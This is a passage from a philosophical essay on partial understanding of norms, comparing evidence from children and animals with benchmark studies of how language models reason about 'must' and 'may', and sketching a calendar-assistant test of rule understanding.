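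On the reasons view, an agent can respond to more or fewer of the considerations behind a rule, and in a wider or narrower range of situations. The controversial requirement that the agent also care looks more like a yes-or-no condition. But if Greenberg is right, an agent that doesn't care can still have thoughts about obligation, though it lacks full mastery of the concept. Semler distinguishes agents that can do wrong from agents that deserve blame for it, which adds thresholds to these degrees.

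Searle allowed degrees of understanding in people but not in computers, so in his view a program that scored 1 on all five abilities would still understand nothing. Someone who agrees with him could use the scores to compare Mira with a new colleague, but would have to treat the assistant's scores only as a record of what it does.

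## Partial understanding of norms in children and animals

Adults who understand obligation did not understand it as babies. Unless children acquire the whole ability at once, they go through a stage of understanding norms only partly, and some animals may stay at such a stage all their lives. If so, we can't dismiss a machine's understanding just because it is incomplete.

### The puppet that played wrongly

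Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello looked for early signs of this understanding in *The Sources of Normativity* (2008). An adult taught two- and three-year-olds a simple new game with an invented name, such as "daxing", and played it with them. Then a puppet, worked by a second adult, asked to join in and made a move that was a mistake in the game. In a control condition, the puppet made the same movement in a context where it wasn't a mistake.

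Both age groups more often protested, criticised the puppet or tried to teach it when the move was a mistake, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, a review of such studies, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023) quotes a typical protest: "No, it does not go like this!"

The control condition makes this good evidence, because children who were only surprised by an odd movement would have objected to it in both conditions. These children objected to it as a move in the game, so they had learned what counts as playing correctly and were holding someone else to it.

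Heyes still thinks that findings like this often fit rival theories equally well. For example, a child might correct the puppet because adults have smiled at her corrections before. In a reply, Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) accept much of Heyes's case against the view that people are born with mechanisms for norms, but they think the alternative assumes too little. This dispute is mainly about where the ability comes from. Whatever the answer, a two-year-old who treats the same movement differently inside and outside the game has a small part of what functionalists mean by representing a norm.

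### The squeaky mice

Denise Cummins tested whether young children reason differently about what must be the case and what is the case, in *Evidence of Deontic Reasoning in 3- and 4-Year-Old Children* (1996). The children saw toy mice inside and outside a toy house and learned that some of them squeaked when squeezed. In one version, the children heard a rule that all squeaky mice must stay in the house, and had to check whether any mouse was breaking it. In the other, they heard a claim that all squeaky mice are in the house, and had to check whether it was true. (This is a simplified form of the selection task, which researchers also give to adults and language models.)

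In both versions, the right answer is to squeeze the mice outside, because a mouse indoors can't break the rule or make the claim false, whether it squeaks or not. But children of both ages chose the mice outside far more often when checking the rule than when checking the claim.

These children distinguished "must" from "is", since they looked for mice that were where they must not be. It is less clear that they have a special talent for reasoning about rules. A child asked whether anyone is breaking a rule is prompted to look for an offender, while a child asked whether a claim is true has to work out that she should look for a counterexample. That hint may partly explain the difference in performance on the two tasks.

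### Which abilities come first

Children seem to recognise violations before they understand much about other people's beliefs. They begin protesting at two or three, but according to *Human and nonhuman norms* (Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra, 2024), most developmental psychologists think that children can't attribute beliefs until about four and a half. Children become willing to give up something of their own to punish wrongs done to others later still. Heyes cites evidence that six-year-olds will do this when someone has divided things unequally between two other people.

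These ages come from different experiments, so they may partly reflect how hard each task was. Still, they are hard to reconcile with theories that define norms partly in terms of people's beliefs. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, a person follows a social norm only if she believes that most people conform to it and that most people believe they ought to. A three-year-old who can't yet think about what others believe couldn't follow a norm in this sense. Either she isn't responding to a norm when she corrects the puppet, or it is possible to respond to a norm without thinking about others' beliefs. The second seems more plausible to me, and it weakens Brandl and Esken's argument that understanding social norms requires mindreading, at least if mindreading includes attributing beliefs.

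A three-year-old also understands something about permission, since she knows that a teacher can allow talking in class. But she can do all this without being able to explain what a rule is for or what someone owes after breaking it. This is a clear case of partial understanding, because she grasps some of the connections that an adult does and will learn the others over several years.

### Six ways in which norms can vary

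Animals can't say that another has made a mistake, so researchers have to rely on how animals treat one another. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews describe an impasse over what to look for. Some researchers require an animal to represent a rule, some require it to feel that something is wrong, and others require it to think as part of a "we", so an experiment that would satisfy one group means little to another.

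Andrews and colleagues therefore start from behaviour, defining a normative regularity as a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community. Queuing qualifies, as it did for Malle and colleagues, but drinking water on a hot day doesn't, because thirst explains it. Social maintenance can also be positive, as when a group is friendlier to newcomers who adopt its ways.

Andrews and colleagues then describe six dimensions along which the processes behind such patterns vary:

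| Dimension | Lowest level | Highest level | Possible animal case above the lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-following | The pattern emerges from shared biology | Individuals state rules in a public language | Baboons may represent ranks in a language-like format |
| Behavioural understanding | Individuals anticipate behaviour from its surface features | Individuals think about what others believe that others believe | Many species recognise goals and ignorance |
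| Collective agency | Each individual pursues its own goals | Individuals identify with the group | Chimpanzees hunt in groups |
| Motivation | Conforming brings an immediate benefit | Individuals conform for no further reward | Cleaner fish cooperate more when other fish are watching |
| Punishment | The injured party responds | Institutions punish | Male cleaner fish chase away females that cheat |
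| Pedagogy | Adults tolerate some learners near them | Institutions teach | Meerkats teach their young to handle scorpions |

Several of these cases are controversial. Researchers disagree, for instance, about whether hunting chimpanzees share a goal or merely use one another.

The framework lets researchers profile a species, a community or a single norm instead of giving it one score. Andrews and colleagues sketch hypothetical profiles for chimpanzees, three-year-old children and Mormon crickets. The crickets march in swarms and cannibalise those that stop, which makes marching a socially maintained pattern, though nobody would say that a cricket thinks it ought to march. Andrews and colleagues accept this result because they would rather begin with too many cases than exclude some by definition.

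This makes sense for studying how norms arise, but an animal can hold a low position in the framework without understanding norms at all. The cricket at the bottom, much like the thermostat, conforms to a pattern without understanding it. The levels also don't always rise with intelligence. Andrews and colleagues point out that keeping track of favours, the second level of motivation, may take more thought than conforming for no further reward, the fourth.

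### Cleaner fish and vervet monkeys

The clearest case of an animal punishing on another's behalf comes from cleaner fish. They eat parasites off larger "client" fish but prefer to eat their mucus, which harms the clients. When a female cleaner eats mucus, her male partner chases her away. She hasn't bitten him, but a bitten client may swim off, and then he loses his meal. Cleaners also cheat more when their partner can't see them. In this they seem similar to the employee who took "must not" to mean "will get punished for".

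In an experiment with vervet monkeys, researchers trained some groups to prefer blue corn and others to prefer pink. Infants picked up the preference of the group they were born into. When monkeys later moved to a group with the opposite preference, they switched, although both colours were available. They may have been following a norm about what "we" eat, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) gives a simpler explanation, that the newcomers copied the majority. This is a sensible habit for an animal that doesn't know which food is safe. To show that the monkeys were following a norm, researchers would need to find that the group treated monkeys worse for eating the wrong colour or better for eating the right one.

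It is harder to tell whether chimpanzees understand norms. Adults often let infants steal their food and jump on them, and attacks on infants provoke loud protests from bystanders. Captive chimpanzees also looked longer at videos of unfamiliar chimpanzees killing an infant than at videos of adults fighting. But *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* (Monsó and Moore, 2023) reports that only one of them displayed at the screen and the rest showed no sign of distress. They may have looked longer only because they had seldom seen such a thing. In another experiment, chimpanzees could collapse a tray to stop a thief from eating stolen food. They did so when the food was their own, but researchers couldn't get them to do it for another chimpanzee.

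Chimpanzees' failure to punish thefts from others removes what would have been the best reason to think that they object to theft itself and not just to being robbed. But this failure can be given too much weight, since it is also uncertain how readily people punish on behalf of strangers outside laboratory games.

### A sense that something is out of place

In *Animal Normativity* (2019), the philosopher Laura Danón asks how little chimpanzees would need to have in mind if their protests at attacks on infants are responses to a norm. On the traditional, Kantian view, they would need to represent the norm, accept it as legitimate and act because of it, which rules out almost all animals. Danón compares two less demanding possibilities.

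The simpler one is primitive normativity, an idea Danón takes from the philosopher Hannah Ginsborg. A small child with no colour concepts might still learn from an adult to put green things in one pile and blue things in another. She can't be following a rule about green and blue, because she couldn't understand it. But she is aware that this block belongs here, and would be upset to find it in the wrong pile, so she isn't just reacting like a machine that sorts coins. She thinks "this fits" or "this doesn't" about the block in front of her. Danón suggests that a chimpanzee could respond to an attack on an infant in the same way, without any general thought that one must not hurt infants.

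The more demanding possibility is that an animal has what Danón calls robust ought-thoughts, such as "one ought not to hurt an infant". To have these, it must be able to represent situations that aren't actual, as in remembering the past or imagining what might happen. Children seem to acquire this ability at about two, and some researchers think great apes have it too. An animal with robust ought-thoughts still needn't be able to think about the norm as a norm, or ask whether it is a good one.

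Primitive normativity seems a good candidate for the lower end of partial understanding, because it already involves a difference between right and wrong actions. An assistant with only primitive normativity might balk whenever it was about to reschedule a client's meeting without consent. But it couldn't plan next week around the prohibition, because that requires thinking about actions it isn't taking now.

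Danón doesn't claim to have shown that any animal has either ability. It is also hard to see how an observer could distinguish a chimpanzee that senses an attack as inappropriate from one that only finds it upsetting. The child with the blocks is easier to judge, partly because she will soon be able to tell us.

### Complying, enforcing and commenting

Heyes proposes studying norms through three kinds of behaviour. Compliance is acting in ways that win others' approval or avoid their disapproval. Enforcement is reacting to others in ways that encourage compliance. Commentary is judging, usually in words, what people ought or ought not to do. Heyes thinks compliance and enforcement rely largely on general learning processes that people share with many animals. Commentary relies on explicit reasoning, which children develop through conversation and other contact with people.

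Heyes wanted to avoid defining norms as rules, because it isn't clear what a rule in the head could be other than a sentence. Westra and Andrews sympathise with that aim but suspect that Heyes's account still relies on rules. They ask what one could comply with, enforce or comment on if not a rule. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, answers that behaviour counts as compliant if other members of the group maintain it by rewarding or punishing it, whatever anyone has in mind. Enforcement is any behaviour that maintains compliance in this way.

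This answer works for compliance and enforcement, although someone who complies in this sense may only be conforming to a rule and not following it. It works less well for commentary, which Heyes still describes as being about what ought to be done. Monsó and Moore point out that "I do not like your behaviour" differs from "Your behaviour is inappropriate", and that Heyes doesn't explain how people got from one to the other. That step most needs explaining, because it is where deontic concepts enter.

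Monsó and Moore also ask whether Heyes would count fruit flies as normative. Female flies that watch others mate with males of a certain colour come to prefer that colour themselves, and the preference can spread as a local tradition. Heyes replies that animals can be normative without language, but only if they both comply with norms and enforce them. So the flies don't qualify unless other flies reward them for following the preference or punish them for departing from it. The vervet monkeys would qualify if researchers found that they reward or punish each other in this way.

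In *Theory-Construction in Comparative Cognition* (*ArtefaCToS*, 2024), Nicolás Sánchez objects that some philosophers who argue for normative thought in animals don't rule out self-interest as an explanation and neglect negative results. He also criticises an earlier argument by Andrews for taking each ingredient of normative thought from a different behaviour, such as the learning of traditions from one and punishment from another. He argues that showing that chimpanzees follow norms would require a single behaviour with all the ingredients.

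This last point seems right. An office where Mira knows the rules and Jonas enforces them has no one who does both. The complaint about negative results applies less to the later work by Andrews and colleagues, which does discuss the tray experiment. Sánchez also argues that we learn little about the mind behind a behaviour by calling the behaviour normative. Bees and taxi drivers both find their way around, but by very different means. He adds that a lack of evidence for normative thought in animals isn't evidence that they lack it.

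### How language models compare

Heyes was writing about people and other animals, so applying the three categories to language models is an inference, not a finding. Some animals may comply with norms and enforce them but can't comment on them, whereas a language model comments fluently but may or may not comply when carrying out a task.

Enforcement is less clear-cut. If the assistant tells Jonas that he should have asked Halden before moving a meeting, and Jonas asks next time, the comment has also worked as enforcement. But whether Jonas asks depends on him as well as on the assistant.

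This makes a single scale misleading. Commentary probably comes last in children and in evolution, but a language model learned from commentary first, and developers then trained it to behave accordingly. The model may therefore have this ability without the ones that usually come before it. A scale that assumes commentary requires those earlier abilities would place the model well above a chimpanzee and perhaps level with an adult. As with the three invented programs, the order depends on how the abilities are weighted, and a ranking that puts reliable compliance first would place the vervet monkey above the model.

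*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, a philosophical account of how norms evolved, treats the generality of a norm, the intrinsic motivation to comply with it and the tendency to correct others as separable dimensions. An agent can have a place on one dimension but not another, and there may be no exact measure of distance in the space they form.

The evidence from children and animals may also not transfer to machines. When a monkey gives up food within reach to eat what its new group eats, the sacrifice is part of the evidence, because monkeys get hungry. An assistant that leaves a valuable slot alone does not go hungry. It forgoes a reward, which could be called a sacrifice, but whether anything is a sacrifice for the assistant is part of the dispute.

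The child's protest is also better evidence of understanding than the same words from a language model. A three-year-old who says "it does not go like this" about a game she learned ten minutes ago is unlikely to be repeating what someone wrote about such games, whereas a model's training text is full of corrections. Shared ancestry gives some reason to expect similar mechanisms in chimpanzees and people. A model lacks that ancestry, but it has a different link with people because it learned from what they wrote about their norms.

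Jonathan Birch (2023), in *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology*, thinks Heyes leaves out something central: the felt pressure to do what a norm requires. If Birch is right, a system that feels nothing lacks a main part of what children have. Heyes accepts that such feelings deserve study but doubts that there is a special feeling of obligation, and wouldn't define norm psychology by it. On Heyes's view, a machine without feelings could still have part of what children have if it complied with norms and others could hold it to account.

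The design of these experiments is easier to apply to artificial agents than their results are. Rakoczy and colleagues kept the movement the same and changed only whether it was a mistake. Testers could write two versions of a case in which Jonas moves the same meeting to the same slot, after Halden has agreed in the first and after it has refused in the second, and see whether the assistant objects only in the second.

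## How well language models reason about what is required and allowed

Researchers have run tests of this kind on language models, changing a word or a logical step and checking whether the answers change as they should. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, so the results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how well current models reason.

### From "must" to "may"

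*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested five models on simple inferences, such as from "the assistant must log the change" to "it may log it". The models, all now superseded, were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two of Meta's Llama 3 models, and Microsoft's Phi-4. Each problem gave one or two premises and a conclusion, and the model had to answer whether the conclusion followed. Some problems fitted common sense and others contradicted it, such as those with the premise "It is not obligatory to care for your children". A third group used made-up verbs such as "flibbertigibbet", so the models could rely only on the logic.

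GPT-4o did best of the five when the prompt included a solved example of each pattern. These are its scores on eight basic patterns, with logging a change as the act:

| Inference | Does it follow? | Correct without examples | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must log the change, so it may log it | Yes | 57% | 82% |
| It isn't permitted to log it, so it isn't required to | Yes | 100% | 100% |
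| It isn't permitted to log it, so it is required not to | Yes | 72% | 90% |
| It isn't required to log it, so it may leave it unlogged | Yes | 97% | 97% |
| It may leave it unlogged, so it isn't required to log it | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| It may log it, so it must | No | 100% | 100% |
| It isn't required to log it, so it isn't permitted to | No | 100% | 100% |
| It may leave it unlogged, so it must leave it unlogged | No | 100% | 100% |

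GPT-4o never inferred an obligation from a permission. The smallest model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), did so on 30% of the problems when given no examples.

The first two rows are puzzling because they test two equivalent inferences, that whatever is required is permitted and that whatever isn't permitted isn't required. Yet without examples, GPT-4o accepted the second every time and the first only 57% of the time. The wording explains part of this gap. In one problem, the premise was "You must take care of your health" and the conclusion was "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o answered that having a choice doesn't follow from having to do something, which is sensible because "can choose to" normally means that an act is optional. But "can choose to" is only one of the benchmark's five phrases for permission. If the five were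 about equally common, that phrase accounts for at most 20 of the 43 percentage points that GPT-4o lost.

Plain "may" can also suggest that an act is optional. If Mira's manager tells her that she may log a change, she will probably conclude that she doesn't have to. "You are not permitted to" doesn't suggest this, so people might also accept the second form more readily than the first. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* gives no human scores on these problems that would settle this. However, it reports that GPT-4o accepted 92% of the inferences from "certain" to "possible", which counts against the explanation because "possible" can suggest "not certain" in the same way.

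The errors in the third row are harder to excuse, because being forbidden to do something is the same as being required not to do it. Without examples, GPT-4o accepted this step in every problem that fitted common sense but in only 45% of those that contradicted it, which suggests that it was judging whether the rule was sensible rather than whether the inference was valid. When the prompt told it to reason step by step, its score on this pattern fell from 72% to 32%, and to zero on the problems that contradicted common sense.

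Across all the one-premise problems about norms, GPT-4o scored 94% when the content fitted common sense, 87% when the verbs were made up and 72% when the content contradicted common sense. Similarly, people tend to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call a content effect.

The benchmark also includes a pattern on which standard deontic logic and common sense disagree. In that logic, "You must tell the truth" implies "You must tell the truth or lie". GPT-4o accepted 60% of such inferences when given no examples, but rejected all of them when given examples or when it reasoned step by step. The benchmark counts accepting them as an error, though a logician could count it as correct.

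Other problems combined a rule with a fact. If the assistant must ask before moving any client meeting, and Thursday's three o'clock is a client meeting, then it must ask before moving that one. Even without examples, all five models got at least 98% of these problems right. They did worse when the problem contained a negation. If Thursday's three o'clock is not a client meeting, it doesn't follow that the assistant needn't ask, because there might be another reason to ask, such as the meeting being the job candidate's interview. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that the models were especially prone to this fallacy, but its table gives identical scores for a different fallacy, probably through a copying error, so the numbers are doubtful.

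Whether norms are harder for models than knowledge and belief depends on the type of problem. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 84% on one-premise problems about norms and 94% on those about what is certain or possible. With two premises, it scored 78% on norms and 63% on certainty. Solved examples raised its one-premise score on norms to 97%, compared with 92% on certainty. But the examples had the same form as the test problems, so the model may have copied the pattern without following the logic.

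### Which card could show a breach

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason published a puzzle that most people get wrong. Each of four cards has a number on one side and a letter on the other. The sides facing up show 7, 8, D and d. People are asked which cards they have to turn over to check this rule: if a card has an odd number on one side, it has an uppercase letter on the other.

A typical answer is 7 and D. The 7 is right, because there could be a lowercase letter behind it. But turning over the D is pointless, since the rule also allows even numbers to have uppercase letters. The other card to turn over is the d, because it could have an odd number behind it. Fewer than 10% of people choose the 7 and the d.

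People do much better when the rule is about what somebody must do. Suppose that each card stands for a client meeting, with one side recording whether the assistant moved it and the other whether the client had consented. The rule is that if the assistant moves a meeting, the client must have consented. The four cards read:

- "Moved": turn it over, because the client may not have consented.
- "Not moved": leave it, because nothing on the other side could be a breach.
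- "Consented": leave it, for the same reason.
- "Did not consent": turn it over, because the assistant may have moved the meeting anyway.

The logic is the same as with the numbers and letters, and the same as with the squeaky mice that had to stay in the house. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wanted to know whether language models also do better with deontic rules. They wrote 80 problems about what people must or must not do and 80 about arbitrary pairings, such as prime numbers and lowercase letters. They gave these to nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose both of the right cards and no others. These are some of the results without solved examples:

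| Model | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3 14B | 98% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 53% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% | 13% |

All nine models did better on the deontic rules with every type of prompt, by 5 to 45 percentage points. The strongest models had been trained to reason at length before answering. The weakest, Gemma 3 4B, did about as well as picking two cards at random, which would be right one time in six.

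Like people, the models reason better about deontic rules than about descriptive ones, but it is less clear that the word "must" causes this. The descriptive rules were about unrelated symbols, while the deontic rules were about the actions of nurses, guards and lawyers. The models may reason better about people than about symbols. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing "if the lamp is on, the visitor must enter the room" with "if the lamp is on, the visitor enters the room".

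Wason thought that people wrongly choose the D because they look for cards that would confirm the rule. Later psychologists proposed that people choose whatever cards the rule mentions, a tendency called matching bias. Adding "not" to the rule helps distinguish these explanations. If a card with an odd number must *not* have an uppercase letter on its other side, the D could reveal a violation. People still choose the 7 and the D, as matching bias predicts, but these are now the right answers.

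The weaker models made the same kind of error. When a rule forbade an act, gpt-oss-20b turned over the card showing that somebody had done it in 95% of cases, but when a rule required an act, it turned over the card showing that somebody hadn't done it in only 55%. None of these rules had a "not" in the "if" part. The gap apparently arose because a prohibition mentions the act that would break it. An assistant with this bias might reliably check the meetings that somebody moved but overlook the changes that nobody logged.

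This bias isn't specific to obligation, and the best models didn't show it on these problems. Gpt-oss-120b and both Qwen3 models always chose the card that could reveal a breach, whether the rule required an act or forbade it. Their training data could have included similar puzzles, since Wason's task is famous, but these problems were new.

Abe and colleagues left out rules that give permission because the correct answer for them is different. If a rule says only that a visitor may enter when the lamp is on, the correct answer is to turn over no cards, since the visitor can't break the rule by entering or by staying outside. Such rules would have been a good test of whether a model understands "may", because a model that treated every rule as a demand would still look for a violation.

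### What the word "must" adds to a sentence

A model could also be too quick to infer an obligation from the word "must". Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested this by adding "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to sentences about everyday life. For example, "I play with the boy's cars" became "I must play with the boy's cars". They asked models to consider each sentence's context and meaning and judge whether it was deontic.

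GPT-4o classified 2% of the everyday sentences as deontic when they lacked an expression such as "must" or "have to", and 98% when they contained one. For five smaller or weaker models, the share rose from at most 4% to between 54% and 96%. Among the four expressions, "must" had the largest effect on these sentences and "have to" the smallest.

People react to these words too, but less strongly. Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how strongly a sentence implied an obligation, with 5 as the highest rating. Adding "must" to everyday sentences raised people's average rating from 1.9 to 3.3 and GPT-4o's from 0.1 to 4.9. The two sets of ratings aren't exactly comparable, since the lowest rating was 1 for people and apparently 0 for GPT-4o. Even so, GPT-4o's ratings, unlike people's, depended almost entirely on the word.

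It is less obvious that GPT-4o was wrong. "I must play with the boy's cars" expresses an obligation, even if nobody has one. If Jonas writes that the assistant must recolour the calendar, his sentence also expresses an obligation, although no rule requires this. Anyone who understands obligation has to distinguish what a sentence claims is required from what is actually required, and the question put to the models didn't make clear which it was about.

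Answers to a stricter version of the question support this reading for some models. Park and colleagues also asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the Korean model Exaone said no to nearly all the everyday sentences, with or without "must". Other models still said yes more often when a sentence contained "must". So the first three models had not simply treated "must" as proof of a binding duty, though the others may have.

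Examples and reasoning also reduced the effect. The prompt for everyday sentences might include "Employees must follow safety protocols in the laboratory", marked as an obligation, and "Employees have to relax and watch a movie tonight!", marked as not being one. With two examples of each kind, the share of everyday sentences that six models classified as obligations fell from 88% to 41% on average. It fell to 28% when the models also had to explain their reasoning. They still recognised 95% of the sentences about people's duties in their jobs and families, so they hadn't just started saying no to everything. (GPT-4o's starting point in this part of the study was 62% and not 98%, a difference that Park and colleagues don't explain, so the size of its improvement is uncertain.)

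One test used 110 cases in which something gets in the way of an obligation. For example, a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank on Saturday, but a family emergency calls her out of town that morning. The models had to decide whether she was still obliged to go. Adding "must" to the description made little difference to their answers and didn't consistently push them in either direction, although the word had strongly affected how the models labelled sentences. This makes it less likely that the models treat "must" and "obligation" as the same thing.

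### How often models write "must"

Models respond strongly to words of obligation but use them less often than people do. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 short stories that people had written from prompts on Reddit with stories that two models wrote from the same prompts. People used "must", "should", "ought to", "need to" and the forms of "have to" a combined 25.7 times per 10,000 words, compared with 9.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7.6 for GPT-4o. The study is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review.

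The gap also appears outside fiction and in other models. In essays on the same topics, school students used such words 52.9 times per 10,000 words and GPT-4o used them 25.3 times. In two collections of personal advice and moral judgments, people used them about 50 times per 10,000 words, and eleven models used them between 13 and 34 times.

Hart and colleagues think the main reason is style. In factual stories and answers to questions, the models used "have to" much less than people did, but used "must" and "need to" slightly more. They also used "cannot" more often than "can't". People write this way in manuals and official documents, which make up much of what models learn from. One story prompt is about a mother who fears her daughter is turning into a Disney princess. In the human story somebody cries "I have to! I have to, for my own safety!", while in GPT-4o's version the mother says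 "we really need to talk about these proposals". Further training may also contribute, because it rewards measured answers.

None of this is good evidence about understanding. Human writers differ more from each other in how often they use these words than Claude differs from the people on Reddit. Writers in the *New York Times* used them 13.5 times per 10,000 words, about a quarter as often as the students did. GPT-4o's essays contained nearly twice as many of these words as the newspaper articles did. These differences don't show that the journalists understand obligation less well than the teenage students or GPT-4o.

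The counts also include uses that have nothing to do with obligation. One of the phrases that Hart and colleagues quote from the princess story is "must be a witch", which expresses a guess about someone, not a duty. The counts also miss obligations expressed in other words. An assistant that writes "Halden hasn't agreed, so leave the meeting where it is" is telling Jonas not to move the meeting, but uses none of the counted words. An assistant could therefore score zero while writing such sentences whenever they were appropriate, or score high while using "must" wrongly in every message.

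The gap may affect how readers take a model's advice. Hart and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people may feel less bound by a message that puts an obligation in neutral, procedural terms. If the assistant tells Jonas that "consent is needed", he may take it less seriously than if it said "you have to ask Halden first".

### Longer rules and newer models

Most of the problems so far fit in a sentence or two, but an assistant in an office may have to read a whole contract. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks in which a model has to apply long legal and policy rules to the facts of a case. Some concern immigration and housing in the United States. On the hard cases, the best score was only 44.4% for SARA Numeric, a set of tax problems with numerical answers, and 46.6 out of 100 for housing, on a measure that gives equal weight to each possible answer.

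Dou and colleagues tested leading models in the spring of 2026, so these scores are much more recent than those for GPT-4o. But it is harder to tell why a model failed. A model that calculates a tax bill incorrectly may have overlooked an exception or made an arithmetic mistake, and people who understand obligation make both mistakes too. To help find the cause, *DeonticBench* lets a model translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a programming language for logic, and a program then draws the conclusions. Researchers can inspect the translation to see whether the model misread "may" as "must" or left out a clause. Later work such as *DAR* (2026) builds on the benchmark to study deontic reasoning in models that work with harnesses, software that lets them use tools and take several steps.

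The age of the models matters most for the other results. The inference and keyword scores come from GPT-4o and smaller models, all now out of date. The card problems used somewhat newer models, but only ones that anyone can download, and the best of them already scored near the maximum on the deontic rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a 2026 model, but Hart and colleagues measured its vocabulary, not its reasoning. The strongest current models would have to be tested to find out whether they still fail to infer "may" from "must" 43% of the time.

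### A partly grasped concept or a reaction to wording

Suppose a new employee has been told not to move a client's meeting and doesn't know that the client can lift this prohibition. If her manager asks whether she may move the meeting once the client agrees, she will give the wrong answer however he phrases the question, because she lacks that part of the concept. If she answers correctly when he says "permitted" but not when he says "allowed", she is probably reacting to the words. Consistent errors on one inference therefore suggest a partly grasped concept, while errors that depend on the wording suggest something more superficial.

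By this test, most of the errors in these studies look superficial, because the models' answers changed with the form or content of the question while the logical relation stayed the same. GPT-4o accepted an inference in one form and often rejected it in another. It inferred "required not to" from "not permitted" when the content was sensible, but often failed to when it wasn't. The weaker models checked a rule better when the rule mentioned the act that would break it.

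GPT-4o distinguished "required" from "permitted" even when the verb was nonsense, so familiar content can't explain its correct answers. All five models in that study could apply a simple rule to a simple case. The best models in the card study found possible breaches of obligations and of prohibitions equally well. Models seem to make these inferences reliably, at least in short problems. On this evidence, they don't reliably infer "may" from "must", reason with negations or strange content, or draw conclusions from long statutes.

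People plainly have the concept of obligation, yet they also fall for believable conclusions, choose the cards that a rule mentions and give higher ratings to sentences containing "must". Such surface errors therefore don't show that a model lacks the concept. A functionalist should ask whether a model can correct them when it has time to think or sees an example. The evidence is mixed. Examples helped GPT-4o with most of the patterns it had done poorly on, and they made models less influenced by the word "must". Step-by-step reasoning helped with some patterns but made performance much worse on one of the simplest.

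The tests also cover obligation far better than permission. The card problems leave permission out, the keyword study adds only words of obligation, and Hart and colleagues don't count "may". The inference problems include permission, but only in von Wright's weak sense. None of these four studies covers whether a team leader can still ban what the director has expressly allowed, or what the assistant owes Halden after moving a meeting without consent. A model could get a perfect score on all their problems and still be unable to answer either question.

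## Whether correct answers come from understanding and carry over into action

Suppose a model answers both questions, explaining that a team leader can't ban what the director has expressly allowed and that the assistant owes Halden a notice and an apology. It may have worked this out, or its training text may have contained something close enough to copy. Even if it worked this out, it could still move Halden's meeting the next day without asking.

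### Performance and competence

In a *Nature* paper of February 2026, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities ask how to tell whether a model reasons about moral questions or only sounds as if it does. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, explains their main distinction. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The temp who memorised "never move Halden" performs well, but that doesn't show that she is competent.

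*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of assessing whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. The problem is much worse for a language model than for the temp, who memorised one sentence. The model's training data probably includes most of the dilemmas that philosophers and psychologists have published, along with other people's answers.

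Linguists have also distinguished competence from performance since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, but they use competence to mean an underlying capacity and performance to mean how it shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses this distinction to warn that a failed test doesn't prove that a capacity is missing. A model may be unable to answer in the required format, even though it assigns the right answer the highest probability. Comparisons with people can also be unfair, for example when people get instructions and practice trials and models get neither. Test scores can therefore understate a model's ability, as well as overstate it when the model has already seen the answers.

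Two other difficulties concern morality itself. First, many considerations can matter in a case, and a tester has to know which ones do. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie keeps a surprise party secret, and the day of the week makes no difference. Second, norms vary between cultures and professions. This is a smaller problem for the calendar rules, since the firm can settle what its own rules require.

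Haas and colleagues propose several kinds of test. Some use cases that a model is unlikely to have encountered and that only superficially resemble a familiar wrong. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, a trade-press report, gives their example of a father who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. If a model rejects this solely because it is incest, it has probably matched a pattern, since the case lacks what makes incest wrong. Others look for positive signs of competence, such as the ability to reason by the standards of medical ethics in one case and by military rules of engagement in another. Testers should also vary the wording and layout of each question. In one study that Haas and colleagues cite, models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to write a short reply or pick from a list.

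### A test for the assistant

A calendar version of the sperm donation case needs an act that looks like moving a client's meeting but isn't. Suppose that Halden's office is abroad, one hour ahead, and that the firm and Halden have agreed to meet at three o'clock Halden's time. The firm's calendar shows the meeting at two. The clocks are about to go back in both countries, but Halden's government cancels the change at a few days' notice, and the calendar program has no record of this. Halden will now be two hours ahead, so if the assistant leaves the entry at two, the meeting will fall at four Halden's time, an hour late. To keep the meeting at three for Halden, the assistant has to change the entry to one o'clock.

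An assistant that connects the rule with the phrase "change a client meeting" will refuse to touch the entry. An assistant that responds to the reason for the rule will see that Halden has arranged its afternoon around three o'clock, and will change it. But one right answer could be luck, so the testers need several versions:

| Version | What differs | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
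| Original | Nothing | Change the entry to one o'clock |
| Irrelevant change | The meeting is on a Tuesday instead of a Monday, and the question is multiple choice | Change the entry to one o'clock |
| Relevant change | The two sides agreed on two o'clock the firm's time | Leave the entry at two |
| Misleading appearance | The clocks are normal, but the director wants to keep the hour and relabel its time zone, so that the meeting starts later | Ask Halden first |

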